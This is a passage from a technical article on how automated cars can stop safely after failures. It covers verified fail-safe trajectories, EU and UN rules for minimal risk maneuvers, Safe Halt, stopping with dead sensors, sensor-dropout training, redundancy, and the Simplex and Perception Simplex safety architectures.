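F(t) = {x : the car in state x does not overlap O(t)}.

Being in F(t) is not enough. A car one meter behind a truck at 110 km/h has not hit anything yet. Pek and Althoff therefore define a smaller "invariably safe" set S(t), which contains the states from which the car can remain collision-free at all later times. In each planning cycle, the software performs these steps:

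1. The normal planner proposes an intended trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. Prediction software calculates everywhere they could go within the law and the limits of physics.
3. The verifier finds the last point on the intended trajectory at which the car is still in S(t) and can therefore still escape.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory. It tries braking first and, if braking cannot prevent a collision, a swerve into an adjacent lane.
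5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the intended trajectory up to that point, with the fail-safe trajectory attached. If it fails, the car keeps to the trajectory verified in the previous cycle, including its fail-safe ending.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and may move off only with a verified trajectory. In every later cycle, it either receives a new verified trajectory or keeps the old one, so it always has one.

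Calculating S(t) exactly would be difficult, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller set that lies entirely within it. This can make the car reject a safe trajectory but not accept an unsafe one. The smaller set contains states in which the car has enough room either to brake or to swerve. If other vehicles can brake at least as hard as the car, the distance needed for braking is

v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + v × δ,

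where v is the car's speed, a its braking and δ its reaction time, while v_b and a_b are the speed and braking of the vehicle ahead.

If the car and the vehicle ahead both travel at 30 meters per second, the car can brake at 6 meters per second squared and the vehicle ahead at 8, and the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the car needs a gap of 34 meters. It needs 90 meters to stop behind a stationary obstacle. The corresponding formula for swerving gives only about 48 meters for moving 3.6 meters sideways with an acceleration of 6 meters per second squared, provided that the next lane is free.

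The software has to finish all this quickly, since planners may update their trajectories 20 times a second or more. To save time, Pek and Althoff plan the motion along the road first and the sideways motion second. They simplify both into convex problems, which have no false minima where an algorithm could get stuck. Braking and steering share the tires' grip, so the first step must leave enough for the second. If 8 meters per second squared is available in total and the swerve needs 6, then √(8² − 6²), or about 5.3, remains for braking.

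The normal planner can be of any kind, including a neural network, because the car executes only what the verifier has approved. Pek and Althoff ruled out machine learning for the fail-safe planner because that planner must meet strict deadlines and be auditable. Separating the two planners in this way is one of the best available ways to handle an unreliable learned planner.

They tested the method in a BMW 7 Series, including with random steering and acceleration commands, and measured how often it intervened in recorded urban traffic. They conclude that it could drastically reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. However, recorded vehicles cannot react to the car, so the method might intervene more or less often on a real street.

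Fail-safe trajectories are not necessarily MRMs. Pek and Althoff's car can start one and return to normal driving as soon as the verifier approves a new intended trajectory, but under the ISO standard an ADS cannot cancel an MRM by itself.

### When to intervene

Pek and Althoff start the fail-safe trajectory as late as possible, which avoids unnecessary interventions but can make the necessary ones harsh. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes this as a trade-off between comfort during the fail-safe maneuver and the probability of needing it. Its planner uses the same induction. When a trajectory fails the check, the planner gradually shifts the intended acceleration toward that of the fail-safe trajectory until the result passes, so the car may only need to slow down a little.

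Requiring every plan to end at a standstill can also make a planner too cautious. A planner that plans 3 seconds ahead and brakes at 4 meters per second squared could then drive at no more than 43 km/h. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) avoids this by requiring only that each plan end in a state from which the car can still brake without a collision.

A car can also have several planning components for different behaviors, such as following a lane or changing lanes. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a design in which each component must deliver a fail-safe trajectory along with its planned one. A verifier checks the fail-safe trajectory against the worst-case movements of other road users, and fallback layers can use it if a component fails.

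### What the proof assumes

Pek and Althoff guarantee that the car will not cause a collision, which is weaker than guaranteeing that no collision will happen. The guarantee assumes that other road users obey the law. The prediction can allow for misbehavior by individual road users, but a driver who suddenly cuts in illegally could still hit the car. When the car stays in its lane, the planner also ignores vehicles behind it, because the law requires them to keep their distance. This is reasonable for assigning blame but a weak basis for choosing where to stop, because the verifier checks the risk of reaching the stopping place and largely leaves out the risk of staying there. A stop in the middle lane of a dark highway might therefore pass verification even though an inattentive driver could run into the car.

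For learned components, the most important assumption is that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. Verified planning protects the car from planner errors but not from perception errors. If the detection network misses the overturned truck, the truck is absent from O(t), and the verifier approves a trajectory straight into it because the proof covers only obstacles represented in O(t).

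A verified stopping trajectory does help when perception fails detectably. If the lidar and cameras stop working, the last verified trajectory is still valid without new data, because the verifier has already allowed for everything that other road users may legally do until the car stops. The car only has to know its own position well enough to follow the path.

A silent failure is harder to handle. If a monitor takes half a second to flag an unreliable detector, a car that plans 20 times a second will have based its last ten trajectories on bad data. The last trajectory planned before the failure may not help either, because the car may already have passed the point where it should have started braking.

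### Legal limits on the maneuver

The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas, and for automated valet parking. During a minimal risk maneuver, the vehicle must aim to brake at no more than 4.0 meters per second squared and stop "in the safest possible place", given the surrounding traffic and the road. It must also warn its occupants and other road users, for example with hazard lights. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the maneuver must take the remaining performance into account.

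The vehicle may brake harder after a severe failure of the ADS or the vehicle, but the regulation's list of definitions does not define "severe". The limit does not prevent emergency braking for an obstacle, which the regulation requires separately. It does affect the planning of verified stops, because a car traveling at 30 meters per second needs 37.5 meters more to stop before a stationary obstacle if it brakes at 4 instead of 6 meters per second squared. Shuttles with standing passengers have a stricter limit of 2.4 meters per second squared in normal driving, though they may exceed it in an emergency.

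The paragraph on MRMs has no separate rule for lane changes, so a vehicle may change lanes if this leads to the safest possible place and is safe in the surrounding traffic. The same wording could also justify staying in the lane when the vehicle cannot detect traffic on one side.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since March 2026, left the annex containing these rules unchanged and added one for automated valet parking. Vehicles covered by the new annex may drive at up to 30 km/h and must go directly to an MRC after recognized damage or misuse. If a vehicle only appears to have left its ODD, perhaps because of a brief positioning error, it may continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside.

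UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which rely on a driver who can take over on request. Its original 2021 version had the same aim of braking at no more than 4.0 meters per second squared, with exceptions for severe failures and very brief braking to alert the driver. It required the car to slow down inside its lane because the systems it covered could not change lanes. Amendments in force since 2023 allow automated lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. The broader UN rules on automated driving adopted in June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, also cover vehicles such as buses and trucks.

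## Perception and other functions needed until standstill

A car traveling at 130 km/h (36 m/s) takes 9 seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². Whatever triggered the stop, the brakes have to work for all 9 seconds, and the car usually also has to steer and detect what is ahead. If it heads for the shoulder, it also has to detect the traffic beside and behind it.

The table shows how many seconds each function must keep working after the failure. The car starts in the middle lane at 130 km/h. To stop in its lane, it brakes at 4 m/s². To stop on the shoulder, it slows to 90 km/h, takes 5 seconds for each of two sideways moves and then brakes at 3 m/s². It drives to the parking area at 84 km/h. A dash means the car doesn't need the function, and a plus sign means it still needs the function after stopping.

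| Function | Straight stop | In-lane stop | Shoulder stop | Parking area 5 km away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward sensing | 9 | 9 | 21 | 220 |
| Side and rear sensing | – | – | 13 | 220 |
| Localization | – | 9 | 21 | 220 |
| Planning a path | – | – | 13 | 220 |
| Steering | – | 9 | 21 | 220 |
| Braking | 9 | 9 | 21 | 220 |
| Computing | 9 | 9 | 21 | 220 |
| Power | 9+ | 9+ | 21+ | 220+ |
| Hazard lights | 9+ | 9+ | 21+ | 220+ |

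An in-lane stop needs no new planning because the car can follow a path it planned before the failure. To reach the shoulder, the car has to find gaps in traffic as they open, so it must keep planning until it has left the traffic lanes.

Some of the dashes come with conditions. A straight stop doesn't require working steering, but the steering must not pull the car to one side. At 130 km/h such a stop is a last resort because the car can easily drift out of its lane. A car can even stop after its electrical system fails if brake pressure has been stored beforehand. Ackermann (2023), in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, describes an earlier design that continually calculates a suitable pressure and holds it in reserve.

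A car that has lost forward sensing can still stop in its lane, but it cannot react to anything in its way.

### The blind stop

Suppose that all the sensors that observe the road fail at once. The car still measures its own speed and heading, and it has a list of the objects around it from the moment of the failure. It brakes along its lane and covers

v²/(2a) = 36.1²/(2 × 4) = 163 meters.

The stored picture gets older all the time, but the stretch of road that the car still has to cover also shrinks quickly:

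| Time since failure | Speed | Distance left to travel | Distance a person could have walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 130 km/h | 163 m | 0 m |
| 2 s | 101 km/h | 99 m | 3 m |
| 4 s | 72 km/h | 51 m | 6 m |
| 6 s | 44 km/h | 18 m | 9 m |
| 8 s | 15 km/h | 2 m | 12 m |

Traffic that keeps moving is less dangerous to the blind car than anything that stops in its lane or crosses it. If another car moves into the lane 30 meters ahead at a steady 100 km/h, the gap never falls below about 21 meters, because the blind car is braking.

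For example, a vehicle 60 meters ahead, also traveling at 130 km/h, may brake at 8 meters per second squared just as the sensors fail. The vehicle ahead stops within 82 meters. The car with the failed sensors hits it after 5.7 seconds at 47 km/h. A gap of 82 meters would have prevented the crash.

A deer can also run into the lane on an otherwise empty road. If it is 130 meters ahead of the braking car and 50 meters from the lane, and runs toward the lane at 10 meters per second, both reach the same point after 5 seconds, with the car still traveling at 58 km/h. Based on the stored picture, the car would have had no reason to brake harder.

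The verified trajectories of Pek and Althoff would have covered the braking vehicle, because hard braking is legal and the planner allows for it in advance. They would not have covered a deer that the car had not detected before the failure.

Harder braking leaves less time for something else to fail before the car stops. At 8 meters per second squared, the blind car stops in 4.5 seconds and 82 meters. But a driver following 50 meters behind at the same speed has 3.5 seconds before a collision, instead of 5 with gentler braking, and a car without rear perception can't detect whether another vehicle is following.

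A working sensor with a range of only 50 meters covers the whole remaining path from about the fourth second onward. An ultrasonic parking sensor with a range of 4 meters covers it only for the last 1.4 seconds, once the car has slowed to 20 km/h.

### Safe Halt

The UNICARagil project gave its driverless prototypes a second, simpler set of sensors for stopping. These belong to Safe Halt, the emergency system introduced earlier as an example of a fail-safe design. Ackermann worked out its requirements, built it and tested it. It works as follows:

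1. At least ten times a second, the normal planner produces an emergency path from the car's current position to a stopping place. Each point on the path has a maximum speed.
2. The maximum speeds fall steeply at first, at up to 4 meters per second squared, while the car is still in its own lane. This gives other drivers time to react. The car then follows the rest of the path at a creep speed and stops gently at the end.
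3. Safe Halt stores the newest path. To save bandwidth, the planner sends only selected points, closer together in bends, and Safe Halt fits a smooth curve through them.
4. A monitor tracks the abilities of both systems. If the normal software can no longer drive safely and Safe Halt is in better condition, the monitor hands over control.
5. Safe Halt checks the corridor along the path with its own sensors. It slows down or stops for an object, and speeds up again once the object has gone.
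6. After the car has stopped, a remote operator can take over.

The path contains a maximum speed for each position instead of a timetable. With a timetable, a 5-second wait for a pedestrian would make every later time wrong, and the car might take a speed bump too fast. A speed limit for the bump's position remains correct however late the car arrives.

Safe Halt senses much less than the normal system. It has one radar at the front and one at the rear, with a range of up to 200 meters, and 24 ultrasonic sensors around the body with a range of up to 4 meters. Four fisheye cameras supplement the ultrasonic sensors. The software needs each object's position, speed, length and width, but doesn't need to classify it. A pedestrian, an overturned truck and a fallen tree all call for the same response, so the system avoids a task for which cars normally depend on a learned component.

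Ackermann sets the minimum sensing range at v²/(2 × 4 m/s²), which gives 50 meters for the prototypes' assumed top speed of 72 km/h in a city. The formula leaves out reaction time, and half a second would add 10 meters. On a highway at 130 km/h, the car would need 163 meters to brake plus 18 for the same reaction time. The total of 181 meters is only slightly below the radar's stated range.

The thesis does not specify a creep speed. It has to be low enough for the sensors' range and high enough that the car doesn't become an unexpected obstacle. If ultrasonic sensors alone covered part of the path, for instance in a tight bend outside the radar's view, their range would limit the car to about 16 km/h, assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

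If either type of sensor detects an object, Safe Halt treats it as real. This reduces missed obstacles but increases false detections. A brief false detection only slows the car, but a persistent one can hold it in a traffic lane halfway to the shoulder. This is still a sensible choice for the last meters before a stop, because the trip has already been aborted and too much caution does little further harm.

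Safe Halt can still work after the complete loss of the normal planner and nearly all of the normal perception, but it needs localization, trajectory selection, motion control, the actuators and the monitor. Ackermann requires all five to be fail-operational and assumes that engineers can achieve this with reasonable effort. If localization becomes too inaccurate for the car to follow the path, the car has to brake to a stop where it is.

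If Safe Halt fails, the normal software ends the trip and performs the MRM, so Safe Halt's own sensors do not have to be fail-operational.

### When the stored path is wrong

Safe Halt never checks whether its path is passable, and it can change only its speed along it. Whether this is a problem depends on how normal perception failed. If the lidar suddenly stops sending data, the newest path is still usable, like the verified trajectories of Pek and Althoff.

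A silent failure can make the emergency path itself unsafe. If the detection network misses the overturned truck, the planner may draw the path straight through it. Safe Halt's radar must then detect the truck on its own. If it does, the car avoids the crash by stopping in its lane in front of the truck, short of the planned stopping place.

Safe Halt has less protection against a network classifying undrivable ground as road. If the network mistakes a grass bank for a hard shoulder, the path leads down the bank. Radar and ultrasonic sensors are good at detecting objects that stick up, but a ditch or soft ground may return no usable echo. The car could then follow the path off the road at creep speed without detecting an obstacle.

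Safe Halt also can't detect the state of a traffic light and has no information about who has right of way, so Ackermann requires the planner to draw paths that do not cross traffic lights. The planner's map therefore has to show every light, including temporary ones at roadworks.

Keeping a few older paths as well would be an improvement, since monitors take time to flag a bad network. The car can use an older path only if it is still close to that path. The thesis warns more generally that switching between trajectories that are far apart is dangerous in itself.

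The road tests were much milder than a highway emergency. Ackermann tested Safe Halt in a prototype on a test site at about walking pace, with only the radars active. The vehicle started from standstill, already in Safe Halt mode, so the tests did not include the handover from normal driving. It stopped for a stationary soft target shaped like the rear of a car, waited, and continued to the end of its path after someone pulled the target away. It also stopped for a real BMW i3.

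The software usually produced a new trajectory within 100 milliseconds of the last, as required, though a few came slightly late because the computer had no real-time guarantee. The prototype did not yet send a signal that the maneuver was over, and nobody had fully tested the activation of the hazard lights and warning displays. These tests support the basic mechanism, but they give no rate of missed obstacles and provide little evidence about performance in rain, fog or darkness, which the project excluded from its trials.

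### Stopping with some sensors dead

Safe Halt has its own sensors, so it does not depend on the main ones. A car without a second set must rely on whichever sensors still work. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), from researchers at Keio University in Japan, works out what such a car should do on a highway. The simulated car has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras, and the researchers traced which sensors supply each piece of information the car needs to stop.

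| Sensors lost | Effect on the car's information | Effect on the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Forward cameras | No lane markings | Straight stop only |
| Right-side camera | Poorer view of the shoulder | No shoulder stop |
| Lidar alone, or radar alone | Larger errors in distance and speed | Assume the worst case within those errors |
| Lidar and front radars | Nothing known about the lane ahead | Stop before an imagined obstacle |
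| Lidar and rear radars | Nothing known about vehicles behind | Hold speed at first, if the road ahead allows |
| Lidar and left radars | Nothing known about traffic on the left | No lane changes to the left |

Some of these rules are stricter than necessary. The researchers rule out stopping on the shoulder after the loss of the right-side camera, although they list the lidar and forward cameras as also able to recognize it. They also leave out satellite positioning because it fails in tunnels, but a car with a good map and a position fix could keep to its lane without seeing the markings.

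The strategy places a virtual object wherever the car cannot see, and the car drives as if the object were real. The object in front is a stationary obstacle at the last known position of the vehicle ahead, or 200 meters away if there was none. The object behind is a vehicle traveling at the speed limit from the last known position of the vehicle behind, or from 80 meters back if there was none. The object beside the car is a vehicle moving at the same speed, which rules out a move into that lane.

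The car then calculates how hard to brake. With D meters to the virtual obstacle, it aims to stop within 90% of that distance:

a = v²/(2 × 0.9 × D).

The resulting deceleration must lie between 2 and 6 meters per second squared. If the vehicle is traveling at 130 km/h on an empty road when the failure occurs, it decelerates at 3.6 meters per second squared and stops after 180 meters, much like in the blind stop calculated above.

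The researchers call these assumptions the worst case, which is only partly right. The rule is pessimistic in one respect, because no vehicle can stop instantly at the point where the car last detected it. But it also assumes that nothing new enters the gap. The deer could run into the lane 130 meters ahead, where the strategy assumes that the road is clear, or a vehicle could cut in and then brake.

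The strategy also accounts for the vehicle behind. If that vehicle would reach the car within 5 seconds at current speeds, the car holds its speed for a while, unless avoiding the obstacle ahead requires braking at 4 meters per second squared or more. The researchers tried this in three simulated scenarios.

In the first scenario, the lidar and two front radars fail while the car is traveling at 25 meters per second (90 km/h). A vehicle was last seen 100 meters ahead, and another is 50 meters behind, closing at 2 meters per second. The car interrupts its braking three times to give the driver behind more room, then has to make up for the lost braking. It stops 1.3 meters short of the virtual obstacle, having used nearly all of its 10-meter margin. The simulation counted the car as stopped at 2 meters per second. If the 1.3 meters was measured at that point, braking at 4 meters per second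 squared would use up another half a meter.

In the second scenario, the lidar and two rear radars have failed, and the car is traveling at 22 meters per second. It cannot detect a vehicle 50 meters behind that is approaching at 30 meters per second. If the car simply brakes at 4 meters per second squared, the vehicle hits it after 2.75 seconds. With the new strategy, the car mostly holds its speed for the first 5 seconds, braking only when the vehicle ahead slows down, and avoids the crash.

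The stated speeds and distances imply a collision at about 3.6 seconds rather than 2.75, so the exact time is uncertain, but constant braking would still end in a crash. The more important condition is that the driver behind notices the car's warning display and starts braking 2 seconds later. A driver who never reacted would catch up within about 6 seconds even if the car did not brake at all. Holding speed gives an attentive driver more time, but the car then drives farther with damaged sensors.

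In the third scenario, the car is in the middle lane at 25 meters per second and has lost its lidar and left radars, but sensing on the right still works. The car brakes for slower traffic, lets a vehicle pass on the right, starts its first lane change after 7.5 seconds and moves onto the shoulder after 12 seconds. Side sensing therefore has to last more than 12 seconds, close to the 13 seconds in the table at the start of this section.

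*Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* leaves one conflict unresolved. In the first scenario, the car risks being hit by a real vehicle from behind to avoid an obstacle that may not exist. The strategy gives priority to avoiding a frontal collision, partly because a driver who hits the vehicle ahead is usually legally at fault. That seems a poor reason when only the vehicle behind is certain to be there. A better rule would weight the probability of each collision by its severity, but this would require an estimate of how often a stationary obstacle appears in a lane that was clear a few seconds earlier.

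The simulation passed the positions of other vehicles directly to the decision software, with errors added by rule, and each sensor either worked or failed completely. It did not test how a perception network behaves when one of its inputs disappears.

### Training a network to lose a sensor

A network that combines camera and lidar data usually has one branch that extracts features from the images and another that extracts them from the lidar points. Both branches place their features on the same top-down map of the surroundings, and later layers combine the features and locate the objects.

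If every training example contains data from both sensors, the later layers learn to depend on both. They may take an object's class mainly from the cameras and its distance mainly from the lidar. When the lidar fails, its map fills with zeros, a pattern the network never encountered in training. A patch of road that returns no lidar points can also produce zeros, so the network may treat the missing data as evidence that the road is empty and perform worse than a network trained on cameras alone.

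The usual remedy is to remove sensors at random during training. Half of the examples might be complete, a quarter might lack the camera images and a quarter the lidar points, while the correct answers stay the same. Training then minimizes a combined error:

E = ½ E(both) + ¼ E(camera only) + ¼ E(lidar only).

When some training examples have missing sensors, the network cannot reduce its error by relying on one sensor for everything. The share of these examples is a compromise, since adding more can slightly reduce accuracy when all sensors work. If a lidar fails once in 10,000 hours and the car then stops within 9 seconds, the car spends only one part in 4 million of its driving time without the lidar. The incomplete examples deserve more weight in training than that because a mistake is much more likely to matter during an emergency stop.

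Another remedy is to give each branch its own output layers, so that the camera branch can produce a complete object list without the lidar. A selector uses the combined result while both sensors work and switches to the working branch when diagnostics detect a failure. This takes more computing power, but engineers can test each branch separately, and a failed lidar cannot affect the camera branch. When the vehicle is coming to a stop, this predictability matters more than some loss of accuracy. Designers can combine the two remedies.

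Neither remedy prepares the network for every fault. Removing a sensor in training simulates a complete loss of its data, as when a cable is cut. But a camera with a frozen image or a dirty lens, or a lidar knocked two degrees out of line, still supplies data, and the network may keep relying on it. Training on artificially damaged data helps with the kinds of damage the developers anticipated. For other kinds, it may be safer to switch off a suspect sensor completely, because the network has at least been trained to work without it.

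Training also cannot restore information that the remaining sensors never measured. On public benchmarks, losing the lidar usually reduces these networks' accuracy far more than losing the cameras, because the benchmarks measure how precisely a network locates objects in space, and cameras measure distance only indirectly. When the car has to stop, losing the cameras can matter more. In the Keio researchers' table of sensors, radar can still measure distance if the lidar fails, but without its forward cameras the car can no longer detect lane markings and can only stop in a straight line.

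### Why an average score is not enough

Benchmarks such as nuScenes rate detectors by mean average precision. For one class of object, such as cars, average precision combines the share of real objects that the network finds with the share of its detections that are correct. nuScenes averages this score over ten classes and four limits on position error, from 0.5 to 4 meters. The result is reasonable for comparing general-purpose detectors, but several of its features make it a poor guide to how well a detector will perform during an emergency stop.

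The nuScenes score counts cars only within 50 meters and pedestrians only within 40. A car braking from 130 km/h is still more than 50 meters from its stopping point for the first 4 seconds, so a network could have an excellent score and miss every stationary vehicle at the distance where braking has to begin. The score also counts objects on all sides equally, although a parked car on the far side of the road is irrelevant to the stop. Its most lenient limit accepts a position error of 4 meters, which is three times the distance left in front of the virtual obstacle in the Keio simulation.

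An average detection rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. Suppose a network that has lost its lidar input detects pedestrians in 90% of frames. If the misses were independent from frame to frame, a network running ten times a second would have a one in 10 billion chance of missing the same pedestrian for a whole second. But it may instead detect nine pedestrians in every frame and never detect the tenth, who is wearing dark clothes. The average is 90% in both cases, but in the second the car would hit one pedestrian in ten.

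A more useful test scores whole encounters, in which an obstacle appears in the car's path while the car is braking to a stop. The network passes if it detects the obstacle while the car still has enough distance to react and brake. Engineers would repeat the test at each speed the car passes through and with each sensor removed in turn.

Average precision and the rate of timely detection can rank networks differently. In an invented example, network A has an average precision of 50% without lidar and network B has 46%. Over 1,000 test encounters, A detects the obstacle in time in 930 cases and B in 985. A fails almost five times as often despite its higher average precision, so B is the better network for the last seconds before a stop.

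Such tests need many encounters. If a network handles n of them without failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in 1,000, they need 3,000 successful encounters for each sensor loss, with obstacles as varied as those on real roads. They would have to run most of these tests in simulation, where it is hard to be sure that a camera network reacts to artificial images as it would to real ones.

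The acceptable failure rate is higher than in normal driving because the stop is short. Suppose the car makes one emergency stop in 10,000 hours and an obstacle enters its path in one stop out of 100. A car without perception would hit something about once in a million hours. A network that misses 5% of obstacles would reduce this to once in 20 million hours, so even mediocre perception is well worth keeping running for the 9 seconds of the stop.

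That calculation assumes that the chance of an obstacle is independent of the reason for the stop. This is reasonable if the car is stopping because a connector has come loose in the lidar. But if it is stopping because its monitor has detected that perception is unreliable in the scene ahead, the chance of an obstacle in the path may be far higher than one in 100, and the obstacle may be of the kind that the network tends to miss.

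## Redundant channels and backup systems

A car that must keep braking, steering and sensing for 9 to 21 seconds after a failure needs equipment that still works, so engineers add extra channels. A channel is a chain of hardware and software that can produce an output, such as a braking command, on its own. Extra channels help only against faults that leave at least one channel working, and the common arrangements differ in which faults they tolerate.

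### The main patterns

Computers for steering and braking often use a fail-silent pair with a spare. Two processors run the same software on the same inputs and compare results. If the results differ, the pair stops sending and a second pair takes over, so the system doesn't need to identify which processor was wrong. This pattern masks a broken chip or a flipped memory bit, but passes on any error that all the processors share. If a network misses an overturned truck, all four processors wrongly compute that the road is empty, and the comparison detects no fault because their results match.

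With two-out-of-three voting, three channels work at once and the system acts when at least two agree. One bad channel is outvoted immediately, without a switchover. Voting is also a compromise between missed obstacles and false alarms. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one empty scene in 1,000, all independently:

| Car brakes when | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
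|---|---|---|
| Any channel detects an obstacle | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| Two of three detect it | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| All three detect it | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Majority voting among three channels does not stop an error that two of them make together, or an error in the voter itself. Once one channel has failed permanently, comparing the remaining two can still reveal a disagreement but not which channel is wrong, so the car should start its fallback then instead of waiting for another fault.

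Another approach pairs a channel that performs the task with one that checks the result, like Pek and Althoff's planner and verifier. A simpler checker might reject any trajectory that passes within a meter of an obstacle or requires more grip than the tires have. Both kinds of checker stop planning errors but not errors in the obstacle data.

A checker that can only block the output makes the system fail-safe at best. On a press, blocking the output stops the ram, which is a safe state, but on a highway it leaves a car at 110 km/h with no trajectory to follow. In Stolte and colleagues' terms, operability is then −1, so the system is fail-unsafe. To avoid this, the car needs another channel that can supply a safe trajectory and a selector that still works after the fault. If the added channel can only stop the car, the ADS as a whole is only fail-safe, whereas a channel that can drive at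 reduced speed makes it fail-degraded.

The checker can fail too. If it wrongly rejects good trajectories, the car makes needless stops. If it wrongly accepts bad ones, nobody notices until the planner makes a mistake, so the car should regularly test the checker with deliberately bad trajectories.

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simple, verified backup. The high-performance controller, which may be learned, normally operates the machine. Decision logic switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover it.

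For example, suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle, and its backup can brake at 5 meters per second squared, so it needs 40 meters to stop the car. The learned controller requests an acceleration of 2 meters per second squared for the next tenth of a second. The car would cover about 2 meters in that time and then need 40.8 meters to stop. If the obstacle is 43 meters away, the logic allows the request, because about 41 meters would remain. If the obstacle is 42 meters away, the logic switches to the backup, because only about 40 meters would remain.

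The Simplex architecture masks even badly wrong commands from the learned controller by switching to a backup controller. But the switching logic needs accurate inputs, such as the distance to an obstacle. If that distance comes from the same perception network whose error caused the wrong command, the backup never takes over.

A separate stopping system with its own sensors, such as Safe Halt, largely avoids this problem, but errors in the stored path, localization and actuators still affect it.

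### What copies of a network have in common

Running the same network on two computers protects against a chip fault in one of them, but both copies make the same perception errors. A third copy would make them too, so a vote among the three would not detect them.

Using two different networks helps, though usually much less than their individual failure rates suggest. Let p be the probability that a channel fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when it has to work, such as an obstacle in the car's path. Let β be the share of its failures that also affect the other channel. The probability that both fail is then roughly

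βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each channel fails on one demand in 10,000, the results are as follows:

| Share of failures in common (β) | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100% (identical copies) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If a tenth of failures are shared, the pair fails about 1,000 times as often as two independent channels would. The pair still fails only a tenth as often as a single channel, which may make the second channel worth having, but a safety case that multiplied the two failure rates would greatly underestimate how often the pair fails.

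Two networks can share a tenth of their failures even if different teams trained them on different data. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is hard, perhaps because of low sun or an unusual object, and each network fails on a tenth of the hard encounters and never on the others. Each then fails on one encounter in 10,000 overall. Even if their failures on hard encounters are independent, both fail on a hundredth of those encounters, or one in 100,000 overall, which is a tenth of each network's failures. This overlap arises only because the same scenes are hard for both networks.

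Developers can reduce the failures that redundant channels share by varying more of the design. Training the channels on separate data keeps a fault in one data set from affecting both, but both can still fail on an object missing from both data sets. Using a camera in one channel and lidar in the other keeps camera glare from affecting both, although heavy rain may impair both sensors. A channel that uses no machine learning avoids gaps in training data, but it may still depend on the same lidar as the learned channel.

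Developers can measure the overlap by running both networks on the same encounters and counting how many of network A's failures are also failures of network B. If the failures were independent, B would fail on those encounters no more often than on any others. This measurement takes a lot of data. At one failure in 10,000 encounters, it takes about 300,000 encounters to collect 30 failures of A. If B also failed in three of those 30, the estimate of β would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. Testing scenes already known to be hard produces failures faster, but it misses failures in scenes that nobody has recognized as hard.

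### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies Sha's idea to perception, focusing on obstacles that a car overlooks completely. It lists four fatal crashes involving automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash attenuator in its path. In the other, the Tempe crash, the system ignored a pedestrian it had sensed.

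Their design leaves normal driving to a conventional system with learned perception, here Baidu's Apollo. A separate safety layer looks for obstacles with Depth Clustering, a non-learned geometric algorithm that uses lidar data. A lidar has many lasers stacked at different angles. Moving up from the lowest beam, the algorithm calculates the slope between each point and the next. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it treats the point as part of an obstacle. A 10-centimeter rise over a meter is a slope of about 6 degrees and counts as ground, while a 30-centimeter rise is about 17 degrees and counts as an obstacle.

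Because the rule is so simple, the researchers could prove what it detects. The beams spread out with distance, so a low object far away may fall between them. An obstacle at distance x is certain to be detected if its height y satisfies

y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the lidar and how it is mounted. No comparable guarantee exists for a large detection network. Like Safe Halt, the safety layer doesn't classify obstacles.

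The safety layer brakes if it detects an obstacle on a collision course and the main system has not. The guarantee therefore requires a speed limit, which follows from the braking formula used earlier for degraded modes. For an obstacle 0.75 meters high, braking at 7.5 meters per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit in the simulated car was 17.71 meters per second (64 km/h), which implies a guaranteed stopping distance of about 21 meters. On a wet road that allowed only 4 meters per second squared, the limit would fall to about 47 km/h.

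The researchers also tested the algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. The scenes contained 7,565 labeled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them and flagged 163 possible misses. Bansal and colleagues inspected these by hand and found no real misses. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the real object or offset from it, and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had detected in several pieces.

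The sample is smaller than it looks, because the same obstacle is counted again in successive frames. If each obstacle appeared in 50 frames, the sample would contain only about 150 different obstacles, and detecting all of them would show only that the miss rate is below about 2%. The proof is stronger evidence, but it covers only the step that separates ground from obstacles. The later steps, which group points and filter out noise, could still lose a real obstacle.

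In 2,400 simulator runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, the researchers deleted that vehicle from the main system's detections. When the car was below the speed limit, those runs had the same outcomes as if it had braked fully from the start. When it was above the limit, it collided more often than it would have with immediate braking.

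The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it requires the laser light to return to the sensor. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. For the simulated lidar, which has a range of 100 meters, that would lower the speed limit to about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog. The guarantee doesn't hold for very dark, transparent or mirror-like surfaces, or when the lidar has failed.

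A false detection by the safety layer causes unnecessary braking because the main system has correctly detected nothing there. The proof gives no upper bound on how often this happens.

### Letting the safety layer do more than brake

Perception Simplex responds to every dangerous miss by stopping, even if the car could easily steer around the obstacle. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, propose a less drastic response:

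1. The safety layer checks the action that the learned system proposes.
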